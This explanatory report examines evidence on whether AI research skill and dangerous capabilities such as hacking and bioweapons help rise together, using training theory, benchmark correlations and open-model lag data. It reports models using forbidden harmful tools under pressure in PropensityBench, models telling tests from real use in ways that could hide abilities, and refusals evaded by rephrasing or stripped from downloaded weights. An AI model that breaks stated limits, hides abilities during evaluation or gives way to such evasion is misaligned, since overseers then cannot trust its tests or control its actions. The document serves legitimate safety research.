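# Empirical evidence on transfer between AI research skill and dangerous capabilities

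## What it means for AI research skill and dangerous capabilities to go together

A large language model learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. One such model can usually write software, solve mathematics problems, summarise scientific papers and answer questions about biology. Developers and governments worry that it could also break into computer systems, help someone make a biological weapon, or speed up the development of AI itself. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI from causing large-scale harm, want to know whether the useful and dangerous skills arrive together, and whether a developer could train for one set without the other. The two are linked in programming, for example, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that systems that write functional code also help create malware.

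### The plan behind the question

Interest in the question comes largely from a plan to have AI systems do much of the safety research, mostly alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out an early version in *alignment mvp*. He proposed building a system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to help align its more capable successors. He did not think the system needed to be smarter than the best human experts. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with two colleagues, said that "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains would be enough, and that the company expected these to be easier to align than general-purpose ones.

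Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny develop the idea in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. They would hand safety work to models only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker models are easier to oversee, less able to seize power, and less harmful if stolen. They would also accept a model with very uneven abilities, such as one far beyond any human at proofs and certain branches of mathematics, if a safety project needed it.

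Their stated goal is for models to be able to automate safety work earlier, relative to when they reach more dangerous milestones. This only requires research skill to come first by a useful margin, which is a milder demand than a model that is excellent at research and permanently poor at hacking or weapons work. If the skills rise in lockstep, though, neither is possible.

*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong essay, makes the opposing case. It argues that the same weaknesses hold back safety research and AI research in general: poor judgement about evidence, trouble with messy concepts, and unreliability on tasks with no known right answer. Fixing these weaknesses for one kind of research would therefore help the other. The author doubts that anyone could train a model to be good at philosophy without improving its other abilities, but would reconsider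 if someone showed a narrow skill improving with no general mechanism behind it. Supporters of the plan concede part of this. OpenAI's 2022 text acknowledges that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that competitive training methods may naturally produce models that are superhuman in some dangerous area before anyone can trust them with safety work.

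### What AI research consists of

Much of the daily work of AI research is programming. A researcher reads earlier papers, thinks of a change to a model or its training, writes and debugs the code, runs the experiment and judges whether the result means anything. Researchers also use mathematics to design methods and for statistics. AI agents, models that can use tools and act over many steps, already run versions of this loop. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built such agents on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains a target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and tries to improve the target's scores on safety tests while largely preserving its general ability.

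Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes a similar division of labour in *Alignment is not solved*. Over 2025, he writes, Claude took over nearly all the writing of research code and most of the reading of model transcripts, and could run standard procedures mostly on its own. Choosing which questions deserve an experiment is harder to hand over. He made the same distinction in a 2023 AXRP podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, where he expected machine learning in general to become good at designing and running experiments and wanted alignment researchers to concentrate on automating the choice of direction. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) divides tasks by whether the results can be checked. Agents can take tasks with a numerical score that anyone can verify, while people still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

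"Research skill" includes several skills, which may relate to dangerous capabilities in different ways. A model could improve a lot at coding while barely improving at choosing good research questions.

### The three dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could help cause large-scale harm. Three of them matter here.

Offensive cyber ability is skill at attacking computer systems. It includes finding security flaws in software (vulnerability discovery) and turning known flaws into working attacks (exploit development). Because it involves working with code, it is the dangerous capability closest to ordinary programming.

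Help with biological weapons depends more on knowledge, including details about pathogens and the kind of laboratory advice an experienced scientist gives a beginner. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Building such a weapon also requires materials and equipment, and experts find it hard to say how much of an obstacle that remains.

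Automated AI development means models doing the research that produces better models. Unlike in hacking and weapons work, the useful skill and the dangerous one are nearly the same activity. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical alignment research (running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt writes that the abilities needed for empirical research overlap very heavily with those needed to automate AI research in general. Leike had conceded this from the start, since most of the time in empirical alignment work goes on the same things as in any machine-learning project. If a developer can separate safety research from AI development at all, it is probably in conceptual work. Whether research skill can be separated from hacking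 and biology skills is less settled.

### How a model gets its skills

Developers cannot simply choose which skills a model learns. OpenAI describes its large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. Most models go through three kinds of training, and a dangerous skill could appear, strengthen or weaken during any of them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model reads text split into short pieces, called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines the objective as maximising the sum, over all positions *t*, of log *P*(*x*ₜ | everything before *x*ₜ), where *P* is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The objective is the same for every subject.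 A machine-learning paper, a virology paper and a discussion of a security flaw are all text to predict, and the model learns something from each unless developers filter some of it out beforehand.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes afterwards and trains the model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, sometimes with the reasoning written out between them. The mathematics resembles that of pretraining, except that the model predicts the response given the instruction, and the data set is much smaller. SFT turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. Developers can also use it to specialise a model, for instance on a large collection of radiological images.

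In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, a check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect human preferences, or it may come from an automatic test such as running a program to see whether it works. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) writes the reward for the automatic kind as *v* − *β* · KL, where *v* is the result of the check, KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference copy, and *β* sets how heavily drift is penalized. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers prefer automatic checks because every prompt in their training set has an unambiguous right answer. They therefore don't need a separate model to estimate quality, which would add noise to the training.

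This preference may cause some skills to improve together. According to OpenAI, current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. It is easy to check whether a program passes its tests or an attack breaks into a practice server, but few such checks exist for hands-on laboratory skill or for taste in research questions. Coding and hacking could therefore improve together partly because both are easy to score, regardless of how similar the two skills are.

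### Measuring a skill, and the gap between ability and willingness

Researchers mostly measure skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain several hundred programming problems and score a model by the share it solves. Once the best models score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. A model may also score well because it saw the questions during training, and success on tidy test problems often overstates what a model can do in practice.

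Benchmark scores also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A tester who allows one attempt and no tools will usually record a lower score than one who supplies a code editor, a web browser and fifty attempts. A developer who compares research skill and hacking skill has to put similar effort into eliciting each. Otherwise, a model may look weak at hacking only because testers put less effort into eliciting that skill.

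Safeguards can also lower a model's test scores. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. A hacking benchmark counts a refusal as a failure, even if the model could have done the task. Evaluators who want to measure ability therefore test a version with the filters off and, if the developer can provide it, without the refusal training. Testing with safeguards on is also useful, because it shows how much help an ordinary user could get.

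Alignment and refusal training mainly affect a model's willingness to do something when asked, rather than its ability to do it. Leike says in *Alignment is not solved* that it would be pretty easy to make a malicious version of Claude that is just as smart. Users sometimes get past refusals by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, and anyone who downloads a model's parameters can remove its safeguards even more easily. Refusing to write an exploit therefore doesn't remove the skill, so the plan to build a strong researcher that is a poor hacker depends on limiting its hacking ability. Low test scores are also less trustworthy than high ones. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability, whereas a model that solves a hard task without cheating clearly can solve it.

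### Four claims behind one phrase

People who write that skills "generalize together" may be making any of four claims, each of which requires different evidence and leaves a developer with different options.

AI research skill and dangerous capabilities may both improve with scale. Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times the computing power and a larger share of the world's text, and the model is better than its predecessor at both debugging Python and answering virology questions. The larger training run improved both skills. Such a common cause, called a confounder in statistics, can make two skills rise together across many models even if neither affects the other. In that case, the developer might be able to limit one skill by leaving the relevant text out of the training data.

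A stronger claim is that training on skill A causes skill B to change. This is called transfer, and it is negative when training aimed at A lowers B. The LessWrong essay on differential acceleration cites a harmless case of positive transfer, in which training on logic problems improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics benchmarks. Negative transfer overlaps with forgetting, in which a model loses an ability during later training. A model may forget virology during any long training run, whatever the run was meant to teach.

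Or A and B may be partly the same skill. For example, a maintainer repairing a C program and an attacker trying to break into it both look for places where the code writes past the end of a block of memory. No training method could teach this skill for repair and withhold it for attack. But turning a flaw into a working attack takes further steps that a maintainer rarely needs, and a developer might still be able to limit a model's ability to carry those out.

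Finally, A may bring out a B that the model already learned in pretraining. Prompting is the clearest example. Adding the words "let's think step by step" to a question made language models solve more problems without any change to their parameters, so the ability must already have been present. Training can do the same on a larger scale. If a model learns, from RL on mathematics alone, to work through long problems in stages, it may then start to combine facts about pathogens that it saw in pretraining but had never managed to put together. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes pretraining as building a model's foundational abilities and fine-tuning as adapting them to particular tasks, which makes this plausible as a general pattern. A developer who left out the mathematics would only postpone the problem until somebody else got the model to work in stages. Removing the dangerous material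 from the pretraining text would be a surer remedy.

Transfer can happen because A and B share skills or because training on A brings out an ability the model already had, so an experiment that finds transfer does not show which one occurred. If better prompting of the original model recovers most of the gain in B, the model probably already had the ability. If the gain appears only on the parts of B that resemble A, shared skill is the more likely explanation.

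### The transfer ratio

A single number can express how much of B comes along with A. Start from one model and make two copies. Give one copy the training aimed at A, and give the other, the control run, an equal amount of some neutral training. Then test both on both skills:

transfer ratio = (B after training on A − B in the control) ÷ (A after training on A − A in the control)

A ratio of 0 means that B does not change when A improves, and a ratio of 1 means that B gains one point for each point A gains. A negative ratio means that training on A made B worse.

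In this invented example, a model scores 36% on a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks and 12% on a benchmark of exploit development. A developer gives one copy several weeks of RL on research tasks and gives a second copy, the control, the same amount of RL on translation. The research-trained copy ends at 60% on research and 21% on exploits, and the control at 40% and 15%. The research-trained copy therefore beats the control by 20 points on research and 6 on exploits, and the ratio of the exploit gain to the research gain is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3. If the developer had compared the research-trained copy with the original model instead, the gains would have been 24 and 9 points and the ratio 0.375, but part of that apparent transfer would have come from further training of any sort.

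The ratio depends on the units, since ten points on a hard test may reflect more progress than ten on an easy one. A common remedy is to divide each gain by the typical spread of scores among comparable models. If recent models differ by about 10 points on the research test and only 3 on the exploit test, the same invented gains each equal two spreads, and the ratio becomes 1. A reader using raw points would conclude that hacking lags far behind research, while a reader using spreads would conclude that the two keep pace. Saturation also distorts the ratio, because a score already at 95% has almost no room to rise.

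Chance matters as much. If the exploit benchmark has 100 independent tasks, the difference between 15% and 21% has a standard error of about 5.4 points, so a gap that large would appear fairly often even if the true effect were zero. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points and the gap is hard to dismiss as chance. When training barely improves A, the ratio can take almost any value because its denominator is close to zero.

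Readers need the starting levels to interpret even a precise ratio. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that a model can take over safety research at a research score of 90% and becomes a serious hacking danger at an exploit score of 35%. The trained copy scores 60% on research and 21% on exploits. If the ratio stays at 0.3, gaining the remaining 30 points of research skill raises its exploit score by 9 points to 30%, so it reaches the research milestone first. At a ratio of 0.5, its exploit score rises by 15 points to 36%, so it becomes a serious hacking danger just before it can take over safety research.

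## How dangerous-capability scores track general ability across models

Measuring a transfer ratio requires training two copies of a model, and few groups outside the large AI companies can afford that for a strong model. Test scores of finished models are much easier to get, so researchers often check instead whether models with more general ability also score higher on tests of dangerous skill. They clearly do on written tests of hazardous knowledge. The link is looser for long autonomous attacks on computer networks, and looser still for a model's willingness to do harm.

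### Turning many scores into one

"General ability" here means a statistical summary of a model's benchmark scores. The calculation starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used one table for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks and another for 27 base models, which had been pretrained but not trained for chat. The benchmarks included MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and several tests of everyday reasoning.

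Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely models' scores vary, so Ren and colleagues put the scores on a common scale. They subtracted the benchmark's average from each score and divided the result by the benchmark's standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. A model that scores 80% on a benchmark with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points gets +2.

They then chose twelve weights, one per benchmark, that spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. These weights are called the first principal component, and each model's weighted total is its capabilities score. If the weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, one of the stronger open models of 2024, scored 4.85, and the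 tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in scores among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. The share would be far smaller if the twelve tests had nothing in common. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists likewise use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities rather than how many abilities someone has. A strong general factor therefore means that models good at one test tend to be good at the others, but it does not by itself show transfer.

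### Hazardous knowledge

Ren and colleagues compared the capabilities score with a range of safety tests. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares how the models rank on each measure. It is 100% when the two rankings are identical, −100% when one is the reverse of the other, and near zero when they are unrelated. For dangerous capabilities they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity.

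| Correlation of WMDP scores with | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | Chemical security |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | −86.0% | −87.5% | −81.1% |
| Training compute | −85.7% | −91.1% | −83.0% |

The minus signs appear because Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model. A model that answers more WMDP questions correctly therefore gets a lower safety score. Reversing a ranking flips the sign of a Spearman correlation without changing its size, so general ability and hazardous biology knowledge, as measured by WMDP's biosecurity questions, correlate at *plus* 87.5%.

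Counting greater hazardous knowledge on WMDP as a worse safety score suits the paper's purpose. "Safetywashing" means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, and Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined improved as models became more capable. A company cannot present capability gains as safety progress on WMDP, because a more capable model scores worse unless the company also suppresses the hazardous knowledge.

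Across 26 models, general ability and biosecurity knowledge had a correlation of 87.5%, so a model's ranks on the two typically differed by three or four places. General ability had a weaker correlation, 77.7%, with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with no special connection to weapons. Among these models, hazardous knowledge looked like an ordinary part of scientific knowledge.

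Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, predicted WMDP scores about as well as the capabilities score did. Ren and colleagues had compute figures for 21 of the chat models, taken from published estimates or calculated with the rule of thumb 6 × training tokens × parameters. Models trained with more compute tended to score higher both on general knowledge and on hazardous topics such as pathogens.

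Two features of the study probably make the correlations stronger than they would be among today's leading models. The capabilities score includes general exams and medical questions, which resemble WMDP in content and format. The models, all at least two years old, also ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and models that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test of knowledge. Most importantly, WMDP measures whether a model can recognise correct answers, and someone who can pick the right option in a virology question may still be unable to run a virology experiment.

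### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal components work best on a complete table of scores, but no one runs every model on every benchmark. Old benchmarks saturate and fall out of use, and older models often aren't tested on new ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, handles the missing scores in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes that one number for each model is enough to predict its scores.

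The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has three ingredients. *C* is the capability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data sets, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so its expected score is 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

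Epoch AI works backwards from benchmark results, using software to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best account for all the scores together. The software reports a range of plausible values for each model. Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information because the curve is almost flat there, so a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks.

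Anthropic uses its own version of the index, introduced in its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, describes this version as a copy of Epoch's code with Anthropic's private tests added, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal. Few scores connect the two sets, so scores on Anthropic's index are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch's.

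The index gives some indication of a model's AI research skills. METR, which tests how much AI systems can do on their own, measures a model's time horizon: the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. This suggests that models get better at long software tasks as they get better at exam questions and mathematics, but it provides little evidence about how well they choose what to research.

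### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI also compared more than a dozen of its benchmarks with each other and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Models' rankings on two benchmarks were therefore only slightly more similar when the benchmarks covered the same subject.

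Individual benchmarks correlated with the index at a median of 0.90, but this figure is inflated because each benchmark contributes to the index. The lowest correlation was 0.46, so the index predicts models' rankings much better on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI cautions that a few models determine many of the correlations, and that a wide range of release dates raises them. For example, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

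Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains after the general factor is removed. Burnham applied principal components analysis to the scores behind the index, keeping models with at least eight results and filling gaps with the scores of similar models. The largest component captured about half the variation, a smaller share than Ren and colleagues had found on older benchmarks. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, including 0.30 for GPQA (graduate science), 0.26 for WeirdML (writing machine-learning code), and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software). Writing machine-learning code and repairing software, both central to AI research, therefore belong to the same general factor as graduate science.

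Only one other component, which Burnham called "Claudiness", stood out from what random data would produce, and only barely. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

He describes two worlds that could produce such a strong general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer can only improve them all together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers spend money on each because customers want models that can do everything. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores.

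A developer could build a model that is strong at research but weak at hacking only in the contingent world, by choosing not to train it for hacking. Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence for that world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics. Comparing Claude models with different amounts of cybersecurity training is a more direct test.

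Analyses also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnham found two, while earlier analyses found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) or only one. It attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to benchmark sets too small to cover the range of mental tasks. Burnham's benchmarks were mostly reasoning and mathematics. They included hardly any tests of hacking or laboratory work, so a factor for either could not have appeared.

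### Cyber skill beside the general index

Epoch AI's general capabilities index (ECI) contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the organization built a separate index, the Cyber ECI. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI's staff added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and recalculated benchmark difficulties and slopes. They then held those values fixed and estimated each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. A model with a higher Cyber ECI than general ECI does better on hacking tests than its other results would suggest.

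Epoch AI scales every specialised index to rise at the same overall rate as the general one, so the Cyber ECI would not show it if hacking skill had grown twice as fast as everything else for three years. The index can show a sudden jump by one model, or a company whose models go from below-average to above-average hacking skill for their general level.

One such jump came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, and placed the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because these figures compare each model only with earlier cyber scores, they don't show whether a model is ahead because its developer trained it on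 hacking or because it is unusually good at everything.

The same analysis shows that the evidence within cybersecurity is uneven. Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it had to rely on reports from companies that used the model. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations rose sharply after the model's release, but so did spending on the search for them. Measuring how vulnerability discovery correlates with general ability would require a test on which strong models still score differently.

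### How far open models trail

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer another way to compare progress in dangerous skills with progress in general ability. An evaluator finds a closed model with about the same score as a new open one and counts the months between their releases. If dangerous skill simply followed general ability, open models should trail closed ones by about as many months in hacking as in everything else.

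| Evaluator | What the models did | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General benchmarks | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General evaluations of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber evaluations of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | About 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 291 offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |

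Epoch AI published its figure on 29 May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, whose article treated four months as a minimum. Epoch AI also notes some evidence that developers of open models train more heavily towards popular benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

The July 2026 cyber figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cover 70 short tasks, including web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering. On these tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

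The open models lagged further behind the frontier on AISI's simulated networks than on the short tasks. In the best known, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on this attack, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

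Among the dangerous skills measured across many models, long autonomous attacks seem to track general ability least closely. Models that match on short hacking tasks can be months apart on a 32-step attack. AISI gives these network results less weight because they come from fewer scenarios. It also could not tell whether a model failed because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long plan, so the weak fit may have little to do with hacking. A model that loses track of a long attack may also lose track of a long research project, in which case this weakness would not help anyone build a model that is good at research but poor at hacking.

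CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, provides the fairest comparison because it tested the same model in both areas. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, resembled GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in overall ability and Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in cyber ability, so it was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. AISI's network tests suggest a longer lag in hacking than Epoch AI estimates for general ability, but Epoch AI published its estimate before GLM-5.2 came out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated the cyber lag at 5.7 months, which falls between these results. The differences are small and the tests vary, so there is no good evidence that open models consistently trail by more in hacking than in general ability.

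The closed models that GLM-5.2 caught up with predate the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce those jumps. The best closed models have also improved since July. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones" in that comparison, but it failed every attempt at a harder AISI network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A lag in months measures how long open models took to reach a past level, and it can lengthen quickly after a jump.

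### Willingness follows a different pattern

Tests of what models choose to do track general ability much less predictably than tests of what they can do. Ren and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, had an 82.2% correlation with general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, had correlations between −28.4% and −42.8% on three tests. A negative correlation here means that more capable models did worse, so they were somewhat easier to jailbreak. More capable models also tended to repeat a user's opinions more, and this was more strongly related to ability, at −66.8%.

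*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to isolate a model's willingness to use harmful tools. Each task gives the model two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that it did not cause the error. If the model keeps trying the safe tool, it receives increasingly urgent messages, for example about time, money or its own survival. The benchmark has 5,874 tasks, made by combining 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, and covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation (a model copying or spreading itself). The score is how often a model uses the harmful tool.

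The harmful tools are simulations, so a model needs no hacking or laboratory skill to use them. Sehwag and colleagues report that general capability was "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. Among the models they highlight, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest propensity to use the harmful tools and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79.0% under pressure, although both were among the strongest models of early 2025. Giving a harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, while leaving its function and warnings unchanged, raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%.

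This is a stress test in which safe tools fail and pressure mounts, so the rates do not predict how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. They show that two models of similar ability can respond very differently to the same pressure.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, on their knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology, their resistance to an automated attacker over several rounds of conversation, and how usable the harmful content was when they complied. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.326 to 0.557. With so few models, the usual 95% interval around even the largest correlation runs from about zero to 0.86, so the exact values mean little. The trends over time are more informative. Hazardous knowledge rose within every family, resistance to the attacker changed differently across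 families, and the usefulness of the harmful answers did not fall.

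## Why correlation between models is weaker evidence than a controlled change in training

Correlations between benchmark scores are useful for forecasting. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses only existing models to predict performance on complex tasks from standard benchmark scores, and reports that 10 to 20 models are enough for a new prediction. If companies keep building models much as they do now, scores on general tests are a fair guide to how well next year's flagship models will hack.

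A developer who wants to build models differently needs to know how training harder on research tasks would affect hacking skill. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places intervention above observation on his "ladder of causation". As *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) summarises the idea, inferring a cause from a correlation requires, in principle, data from cases where somebody changed something.

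### A correlation of 0.9 with no transfer

Suppose every model has some general ability *g*, which is higher when its developer had more computing power, more data or better methods. Its research score is A and its hacking score is B. Each equals *g* plus a quirk of its own, and the two quirks are unrelated:

A = *g* + *a*
B = *g* + *b*

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Let *g* have a variance of 9 across models, and let *a* and *b* each have a variance of 1. Variances of unrelated quantities add, so A and B each have a variance of 10. They share only *g*, so their covariance, the part that moves together, is 9:

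correlation of A and B = 9 ÷ √(10 × 10) = 0.9

Now a developer trains one model on research tasks until *a* rises by 5 points. Its research score rises by 5 and its hacking score doesn't change. Transfer is zero by construction, yet the scores of many such models will show a correlation about as high as the one Ren and colleagues found between general ability and hazardous biology knowledge.

Adding real transfer barely changes the correlation. If each point of *a* also adds 0.3 points to hacking, the variance of B becomes 10.09, the covariance becomes 9.3, and the correlation rises from 0.90 to 0.93. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, but an analyst would need about 320 independent models to have an 80% chance of telling those two values apart at the 5% significance level.

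### Holding general ability fixed

Statisticians have a standard correction for a known common cause. The partial correlation measures how closely A and B move together among models with the same *g*:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_Ag × r_Bg) ÷ √((1 − r_Ag²) × (1 − r_Bg²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between A and B, and r_Ag and r_Bg are their correlations with *g*. In the example without transfer, r_Ag and r_Bg are both 9 ÷ √(10 × 9), or 0.949. Their product is 0.9, the same as r_AB, so the numerator and the partial correlation are both 0. With transfer of 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.29, so the method works in this idealised case.

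Nobody can observe *g* directly, though, so an analyst has to use an index built from benchmarks, which has errors. Suppose the index equals *g* plus noise with a variance of 1. It then correlates at 0.9 with both A and B, and the formula gives (0.9 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81), or 0.47, even with no transfer. That is well above the 0.29 that real transfer would produce under a perfect measure. A positive correlation that survives the correction may therefore come only from error in the index.

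Correcting real scores for model size has the same problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used results for 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard of open models. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each score from the model's number of parameters, subtracted the prediction, and found an average correlation of 0.48 in what remained. Size is clearly one common cause, but it is a crude measure, explaining only 12% of the variation on one task and at most 52% on any. The remaining correlation could come from better data, better methods or skills that the tasks really share.

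Krakauer controlled for release date, a proxy for everything that improves with time. Date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each of five benchmarks, and removing its effect lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. The pattern also persists among frontier models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in their scores. None of these results settles whether training a model on one skill would improve another.

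Corrections can also go wrong in the other direction. When Krakauer removed the general component from the five benchmarks, the leftover correlations averaged −0.24, which he reads as a sign of specialisation masked by general ability. But he had calculated that component from the same five scores, with almost equal weights, so each model's five leftovers must add up to roughly zero. This alone makes the average leftover correlation about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25. The pairs of tests that stay positively correlated may mean something, but the negative average is not evidence that getting better at one skill makes a model worse at another.

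### Models are not independent observations

The calculations so far treat every model as a separate piece of evidence, but most models are related to others. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. Only six were trained from scratch, and the rest were fine-tuned from those six.

Suppose an analyst finds a correlation of 0.6 between research and hacking scores across the 21 models. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.23 to 0.82. If the fine-tuned versions add no new information, the analyst really has six observations, and the interval runs from −0.41 to 0.95, which includes both moderate negative and very strong positive correlations. The correct interval lies somewhere between these two. Models from different companies can also be related. In the same tests, Miqu-70B, a leaked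 model from the French company Mistral AI, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

Related models tend to get similar scores and make similar mistakes. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) predicted benchmark results for models descended from one Qwen model. Predictions from a method that combined the family tree with other models' scores correlated at 0.719 with the real results, compared with 0.460 for the next best method. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture.

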